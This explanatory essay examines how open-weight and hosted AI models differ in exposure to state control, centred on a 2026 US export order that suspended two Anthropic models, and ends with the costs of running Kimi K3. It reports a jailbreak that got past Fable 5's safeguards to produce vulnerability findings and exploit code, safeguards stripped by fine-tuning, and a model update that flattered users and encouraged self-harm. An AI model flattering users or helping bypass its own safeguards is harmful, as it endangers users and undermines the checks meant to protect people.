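# Open-weight AI models and state control

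## Model weights, hosted models and the two claims about open release

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released open-weight models. Many of the strongest models remain hosted, which means that their weights stay on the provider's servers. People use hosted models through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other programs send requests to the model.

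The difference between hosted and open-weight models matters to governments because it decides how many parties they must reach to restrict a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department needed only one letter to the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two hosted models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analysed the episode days later. A letter could not do the same to a model that people have already copied. Supporters of open release see this as a protection for users. Critics answer that it also prevents governments with good reason to act, and the developers themselves, from restricting the copies.

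### What developers publish when they publish weights

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. Its architecture determines the operations and their order, and its weights are the numbers used in them. Developers set the weights by training the model on examples. Large language models are trained on trillions of tokens, which are small units of text, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But the finished weights are files that cost very little to copy. Anyone who has them, along with the architecture and suitable computers, can run the model and fine-tune it,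 which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour.

Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others can run on a personal device (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

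Open-weight is a looser standard than open source, which traditionally implies that outsiders can see the code, data and methods behind a work. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. Meta releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without training code, and specialists do not usually count them as open source.

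The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven degrees of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to the release of weights, data and code with no restriction on use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a model as open if its weights are available, whatever else the developer holds back. This is the sensible place to draw the line for state control, because a user who has the weights no longer depends on the provider's servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, stresses that a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but cannot close an open one.

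### One hospital, three arrangements

A hospital whose doctors want a model to draft discharge letters from patients' notes can pay for a hosted model and send the notes to the provider through an API. It can also download an open-weight model and run it on servers rented from a cloud company or on machines in its own building.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded copy, rented servers | Downloaded copy, own servers |
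|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the prompts | The hospital and the provider | The hospital, and potentially the cloud company, which controls the machines | The hospital |
| Who can change the model | The provider | The hospital | The hospital |
| Who can end access | The provider | The cloud company can end the rental, but the hospital can take its copy elsewhere | Nobody outside the hospital, unless they can reach its machines |

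NTIA says the confidentiality of a local copy is particularly useful in health care and finance. A contract can forbid the provider of a hosted model to keep or read a hospital's notes, and some hospitals will be content with that. But the notes still pass through the provider's servers, and a government with authority over the provider can ask for them there.

Providers regularly change their hosted models, often for good reasons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to do anything. But a provider can also make a model worse without telling anyone. According to *open platforms beat power plays*, a DeepLearning.AI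 newsletter essay, Anthropic at first weakened its Fable 5 model's answers for users it detected doing research on language models and did not tell them, then backed down after a backlash. A hospital with its own copy of a model avoids such interference, but it also misses fixes unless its staff hear of them and install them.

People who use a hosted model stay in the table's first column even if the developer also publishes the weights. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights and also runs an app. Anyone who types into the app is using a hosted model, with the consequences that has for privacy and access.

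### The points of control between a state and a user

Several parties stand between a government and the hospital's doctors. Each is a point of control, where a state can act on a model or its users.

- The developer trains the model, and a state can forbid it to release the weights or make release depend on a licence or a test.
- The host is the provider's own servers for a hosted model and a download site such as Hugging Face for an open-weight one, and a state can order it to block users, hand over records or take files down.
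- The cloud company rents out computers, and a state can require it to identify its customers or to refuse some of them.
- Chips do the arithmetic, and a state can require an export licence for the most advanced of them, which limits who abroad can run large models.
- The seller builds the model into a product, such as the hospital's records software, and a state can ban the product or set conditions for its sale.
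- The user runs the model or types into it, and a state can prohibit the use, seize the computer and prosecute the person.

The company that develops a hosted model normally also runs it, and often sells the service too, so a single government order covers everyone who uses it. Publishing the weights separates these roles. One organisation makes the model, a repository distributes it, another team may fine-tune it, and a product builder connects it to data and users. The essay *Responsibility follows control* describes this as an unbundling of control. A state then has to deal with each party separately, and some of them will be in other countries.

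In July 2026, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Washington to put Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom American exports need a licence. Uren also wrote that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Both measures target developers. After a model is released, a download site can still delete its copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated person can find the files elsewhere. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, holds that export controls can still work after publication if officials pick the right chokepoints.

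### Publication as protection from coercion

Users of a hosted model depend on a company, which in turn depends on at least one government. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, bases the case for open weights on this dependence in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). Gladstein imagines a dissident who is planning a protest at night and needs an AI assistant to finish by dawn. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her queries. Governments can later ask the provider for information about her, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal it. Companies comply with government requests partly to stay in business in those countries. Hosted services also tend to require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out many people who live under authoritarian rule. If she runs the model on her own laptop,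 no company can give her data to a government or close her account.

The argument holds even if the government is not tyrannical. A provider's promise to resist an improper order is only as reliable as the provider's legal position and its willingness to keep the promise, and a law that protects users this year may be repealed after the next election. Users who already have a copy of the model do not have to rely on the provider or the law. No single government can reach every copy, so coercion by one state does not end the model's use in others.

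Businesses make the same argument in commercial terms. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, a developer of open models, compares hosted AI to renting and open weights to owning. He reports that three providers handle about 88 per cent of production API use among US enterprises. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed an industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories warn against dependence on a few closed models, which they see as single points of failure, and want customers to control their own data and deploy models wherever they need them. These firms stand to gain from open models, so their letter is better evidence of what the industry wants than of how well a downloaded copy protects anyone.

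### Publication as the loss of everyone's power to restrict

Critics mostly accept this account of how publication works, but object that it works for everybody. A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off abusers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer loses all these powers over downloaded copies, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI. People who hold the weights can also remove many of the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. OpenAI could take back its GPT-4o update, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that has more than 3 million downloads a month by the count of Casper and colleagues. Licence terms are a weak substitute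 for this control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but users in China allegedly put them to military use anyway, an example that Özcan and colleagues use to show how hard such terms are to enforce.

One version of this claim also requires no particular faith in governments. Many parties may have a legitimate reason to stop a use of AI: a developer who discovers that its model gives real help to people making a pathogen, a court that has heard evidence, a medical regulator, or an elected parliament. Publishing the weights reduces the ability of all of them to do so, and a later vote cannot restore it, because one company's decision binds everyone afterwards. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk of the release, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. That risk may be close to zero for a weak model, but anyone who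 misjudges it for a strong one cannot reverse the release.

Both claims can be true because they follow from the same fact, that no outsider controls a copy on someone else's computer. Casper and colleagues argue that use without centralised control is key to the benefits of open models, including the decentralisation of power, and also makes the risks so hard to manage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise credits open-weight models with distributing power and reducing single points of failure, and warns of misuse that nobody can monitor. Even the signatories of the Nvidia letter concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They dispute the remedy, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models.

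Both claims can also be weaker than they sound. Tse and colleagues judge that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise. The same requirements prevent a dissident with a laptop from running those models. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the personal agents that activists need.

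### Four questions about protection

The claim that open weights protect against "the state" leaves much unspecified, including who is protected. A hospital with its own servers and technicians, a nurse with a phone, and a patient who chooses neither the model nor the hardware are all in different positions.

The hospital may have to deal with its own government, the government of the country where the developer trained the model, and the government of the country where its cloud company is based. Downloading an American model makes it harder for the US government to cut off a French hospital's access, but the French government keeps its existing authority over the hospital.

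The protection a local copy offers also varies widely with which act the user fears. A government may cut off access to a model, read what people type into it, alter its answers, or punish those who use it. A local copy keeps prompts away from a provider, but it leaves them on a laptop that the police can seize. It also keeps anything that the developer's government had the developer train into the model before release.

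A downloaded copy of a model's weights keeps working but stops improving. A hospital could still run its 2026 model in 2029, but the hospital could replace that model with a newer open one only if some developer were still willing and allowed to publish it.

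## How a government can switch off a hosted model: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. By that night, nobody outside Anthropic could use either one. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block hacking tasks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software.

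### From a phone call to a shutdown

While testing Fable 5, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They reported it to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

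Officials tried for hours early on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that a government caller phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but would not say what the threat was. The deadline passed with the models still running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

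Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before it gave either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy obtained by Bloomberg. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they live, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. It did not cover Americans, but they lost the models too because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

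Anthropic did not comply with the informal demand but complied with the letter in under five hours, which suggests that the threat of penalties was the main reason. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked it to cut off only one customer's access to Mythos, that of a global telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. Press reports identified the company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which denied any link with China.

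It is hard to say how much the shutdown harmed users. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few people had probably come to depend on it. But the US government had ended worldwide use of a commercial model in one evening, without a court order or a public rule.

### What the jailbreak exposed

Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no facts to support this, and Anthropic said officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. In its statement, the company argued that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also argued that if regulators recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new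 one, because nobody yet knows how to prevent them all.

Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk.

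Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some outsiders reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending computer systems ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

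Officials disagreed. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos, and a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of lacking seriousness.

Part of the disagreement is over what a small gap in the safeguards proves. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its output, which was ordinary. Officials had reason to consider what the model could do without its safeguards, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept that skill from the public. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills at once. By Anthropic's account, researchers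 at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the Amazon finding, but it does not make the wider worry about a public model with Mythos's abilities baseless.

Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. In August a federal judge in California called that designation unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.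 In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither court ruled on the June order.

There is also evidence of a security motive that predates Fable 5. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the release, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Outsiders can read Anthropic's account of its tests, but they know little about the government's evaluation except that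 officials say it took place. The motive made no practical difference to users abroad, because the letter would have had the same effect if an official had sent it out of spite.

### The legal instruments

Lutnick used export control law, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software and technology go to foreign countries or people. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian items with possible military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler runs, administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

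The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that a transaction now needs a licence. This avoids the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that no such review had taken place in Anthropic's case, S&P Global (2026) reported.

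Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, prohibits unlicensed exports that the exporter knows are meant for military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. The section also allows BIS to require a licence by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in those countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a provision of the 2018 Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

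That statute also sets out an interagency process with public notice for identifying such technologies. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed this process and whether open-weight models already in public use had the same capability as Fable 5 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

An export order could apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. When someone in the US releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Under this rule, a San Francisco company that gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its own office has exported it to Canada.

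### Why lawyers doubt that answering a prompt is an export

Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's control. Only access to a capability crossed the border, as Reddie (2026) puts it in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The user types a prompt and receives text, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

BIS's own earlier positions make it hard to call this an export. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they are still on the BIS website. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule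 that potential access to technology is not a "release" because it does not reveal the technology.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power. Legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle doubt about existing law, so the bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions.

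The order's scope is another difficulty. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk of diversion to foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The EAR also defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name that item in his letter.

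The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can use a hosted model for distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The laboratory's own model then acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If access on that scale lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, the distinction between using the model and obtaining its technology becomes less clear.

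The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing distillation to recovering source code from ordinary software. Engineers can reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, although the work is slow and difficult. The EAR's deemed-export rule nevertheless leaves object code out. If sharing object code does not count as a release even though someone could reconstruct the source code, it is hard to see why a chat should count as one because of distillation. The distillation argument also fits this order badly. Distillation requires many questions, so officials could have targeted bulk users or suspect laboratories, but Lutnick's order blocked even a nurse in Toronto asking a single question.

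Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which the government would treat some of the model's answers as exports. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a hacking tool that the EAR control, the answer could itself be controlled technology. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate those answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein considered the order's legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground".

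Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both argue that weights fit export law much better than chat access does, because weights are the working technology itself. So BIS used its power where the law supports it least, on a model whose weights were not exported. Published weights raise a separate legal problem because the EAR, with exceptions, exclude publicly available technology and software.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also said that Fable 5 was integral to its platform, although the model had been available for only three days. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week after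 the filing, which left no order to vacate, and no ruling on the legal question appears to have followed.

The legal weaknesses did not help users in June. Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue afterwards, and a court would have needed far longer to rule than Anthropic had.

### The terms on which the models came back

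Anthropic's technical staff met officials repeatedly over the next two weeks, and access returned in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Vetted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Lutnick drops the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces that users worldwide will have the model back the next day | Lutnick lifts the controls, but Anthropic is still coordinating with the government over other partners, some of them abroad |

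After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its foreign Glasswing partners. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's sentence ending the requirement for both models. But Anthropic continued to decide with officials who should get Mythos 5, so the government had a say without any formal order.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments from Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. In its own announcement,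 Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing before release, along with computing power for government research.

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic passed these to the older Opus 4.8. Customers had no part in the talks that led to this change and could not keep the earlier version.

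If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people who downloaded them would have kept the model as it was. They would also have had most of Mythos 5 without a jailbreak, because the classifiers run on Anthropic's servers and do not come with the weights.

The suspension lasted 18 days, so it is poor evidence that Washington can deny a model to the world for long. Rozenshtein expected both sides to want a quick settlement, partly because a long ban on a leading model could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. The harm a government does to itself by shutting off its own exporters grows with every week the ban lasts.

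The June order gave officials more influence over later releases. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show new models to the government before release, and it expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", according to Spencer Fane. Four weeks later Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted by GovCon Wire). At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers. At the July hearing Kessler told members of Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Later that month two House members introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would give the government an explicit shutdown power, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

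### Competitors' offers and the evidence of switching

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three quick moves by competitors as responses to the American order. On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Z.AI advertised access without borders on the customer's own hardware. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

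They are probably right about the marketing, but large models take a long time to train, so GLM-5.2 and the Rio model must have been close to finished when Lutnick signed his letter. At most, the order affected their timing and sales pitch. Sakana's slogan is about American law, not about who holds the weights. A customer who uses a Japanese model through its developer's servers depends on Tokyo instead of Washington, which may well suit some customers.

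Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order lost American providers the trust of users abroad, and that this trust will be difficult to regain. They cite figures from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth could have happened without the order, because the period starts a year and a half before Lutnick's letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not compare the weeks just before 12 June with the weeks after it, which would be necessary to measure the order's effect. A rising share on OpenRouter also would not mean that more people held their own copies of the models, because its customers use them on other companies' servers.

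## What a downloaded copy protects, and who can run one

For eleven days in July 2026, a single order could have switched off Kimi K3, just as Lutnick's letter had switched off Fable 5. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July through its own apps and API. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July, and it met that deadline by posting them on Hugging Face. From then on, Moonshot lost control of the model in stages, and so did any government that could give the company orders.

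### What each step takes away from the developer and the state

K3's files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026). Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about a day and a half at 100 megabits per second. Until the download finishes, Hugging Face can stop it, or a government can order Hugging Face to. Afterwards, neither Moonshot nor Hugging Face can revoke the copy. Hugging Face may still have a record of which account downloaded the files, so a government could learn who holds them.

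Once a model's files are mirrored, or copied to other places, removing the original no longer cuts off supply. Within days, Unsloth's *Kimi K3* offered compressed versions of the model for people with less hardware, and *Kimi K3 GGUF* offers another group's conversions. People can run K3 from these even if Moonshot deletes the original. But both groups put their files on Hugging Face, so one order to that site could remove them along with Moonshot's page. Copies on other sites and on private disks would survive. Companies also quickly began running K3 for others. Willison counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter on release day, most of them at Moonshot's own price, and Google Cloud announced support for it from the start.

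When a model runs on the user's own machine, a provider cannot log prompts, force updates or change the model without notice. A hospital can compute a checksum of the model's files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and compute it again a year later to check that the files are the same. Customers of a hosted model cannot run this test.

This protection depends on a careful set-up. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide to running K3 with the open-source program vLLM, gives a standard command that fetches the model by name from Hugging Face and lets code from Moonshot's repository run on the user's machine. A cautious hospital would save one fixed version, have someone read the code, and keep the server off the internet. Its own government could still demand the server's logs.

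Fine-tuning takes away the developer's control over the model's behavior, including its safeguards, and the developer may never find out. Outsiders can also build on the model. Inferact, a company that worked on the vLLM release, trained a small helper model that raises K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, and published it on the same day. Cost still limits changes to K3 itself, since training a model this size takes even more hardware than running it.

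Moonshot kept more control over redistribution than over any other step. The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI posted with the weights, lets anyone copy, modify, pass on and sell the model, and has no clause letting the company revoke that permission. But a business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Purely internal use is exempt. Under the licence for the earlier Kimi K2, from July 2025, large businesses only had to display the model's name, according to Willison.

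So Moonshot cannot control the hospital's private copy, but it has legal leverage over the large hosting companies that most people would use to access K3. A government with power over Moonshot could try to use that leverage, but it would need foreign courts to enforce the terms against a foreign host.

### How much memory a copy needs

Most people need those hosting companies because of memory. A computer can run a model at a useful speed only if all the weights fit into its fast memory. The amount needed is simple to work out:

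memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. They take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte). Nvidia's H200, a chip that many cloud companies rent out, has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* (2026). K3's weights would fill about 20 of these chips at 8 bits or 10 at 4 bits, not counting the working memory needed to run the model.

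The real figure lies between the two. Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits and released it that way, so a user gains nothing by storing it at 8. However, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains that the company kept some parts at higher precision, so the files take up 1.56 terabytes instead of 1.4. Holding them in memory takes 12 H200 chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with longer documents and more simultaneous users.

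Servers usually come with eight chips, so the practical minimum is two H200 servers, as in vLLM's *Kimi K3* recipe. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* set-up uses four servers, or 32 chips, to run one copy. A single eight-chip server is enough with the newer B300 chip, but eight B200s, which have a third less memory, fall about 25 gigabytes short, according to calculations by the chip-rental company Spheron. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but for serving many customers efficiently.

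K3's design reduces the computation it needs, but not the space it takes to store. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its weights are divided into many groups, called experts, and only some of them process each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so about 104 billion parameters are active, less than 4 per cent of the total. But the next token may need a different 16, so all 896 must be available. A machine with too little memory can read the missing parts from its disk, but Unsloth warns that this is much slower.

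Smaller models need far less memory. A 20-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 10 gigabytes and fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, would need about 60 gigabytes at the same precision, which fits easily on one H200.

The table gives a rough cost for each. The rental figures use the lowest ordinary price listed on gpu-cost.pages.dev for an H200 in June 2026, $3.44 an hour, and assume the chips run all year. The laptop figure assumes the laptop draws 100 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. It excludes the price of the laptop.

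| Model | Weights | Hardware | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 10 GB | A laptop | 2 cents | Under $200 |
| 120 billion parameters | 60 GB | One rented H200 | $3.44 | About $30,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 16 rented H200s | About $55 | About $480,000 |

A real trial gave a result close to the last row. On 28 July, the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 with its full million-token context window on 32 older H100 chips, for 64 dollars an hour. This is expensive for one user. Moonshot sells K3's output through its API at 15 dollars per million tokens, so 64 dollars buys about 4.3 million tokens. Counting only output, Hyperstack's set-up would have to produce nearly 1,200 tokens a second to match that price.

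Large hosts can run their machines at full capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* puts the cost on a big Nvidia system at 11 to 16 cents per million tokens for a workload of coding agents. That figure counts both input and output, and much of the input is probably text the system has already processed, so it is not directly comparable with the 15 dollars. Even so, using a frontier model privately costs much more than using a shared one, and the extra money pays for privacy.

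### Large organisations, individuals and the hosts in between

A large company, a government agency or a group of universities can pay half a million dollars a year for a model close to the best. Moonshot admits that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI posted with the weights, lists a score of 67.5 for K3 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company made these comparisons itself in July, but several of the scores come from outside leaderboards. The hospital probably does not need K3 to write discharge letters, and could run something like gpt-oss-120b for a small fraction of the cost.

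An individual can run a compressed version of K3. Unsloth's smallest takes up 594 gigabytes and runs on a high-end Mac Studio linked to a second machine. But it picks the same next token as the full model only about 79 per cent of the time, so the scores above do not apply to it. An 861-gigabyte version matches the full model about 90 per cent of the time.

A year ago, enthusiasts could more easily run the best open models on their own computers. InfoQ (2025) reported that in November 2025 the developer Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has one trillion parameters, on two Apple M3 Ultra computers at 15 tokens a second with no loss of quality. K3 came out eight months later and is nearly three times as large. If the best open models keep growing faster than the memory of desktop computers, fewer individuals will be able to run them.

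Everyone else has to use K3 on someone else's servers. They still have real protection against revocation, because they can move to another host with the same weights if one government shuts theirs down, but they have little protection against surveillance, because any host can read their prompts. They also rely on the host to run the version it advertises, and it can be hard to detect when a host has quietly compressed the model to save money.

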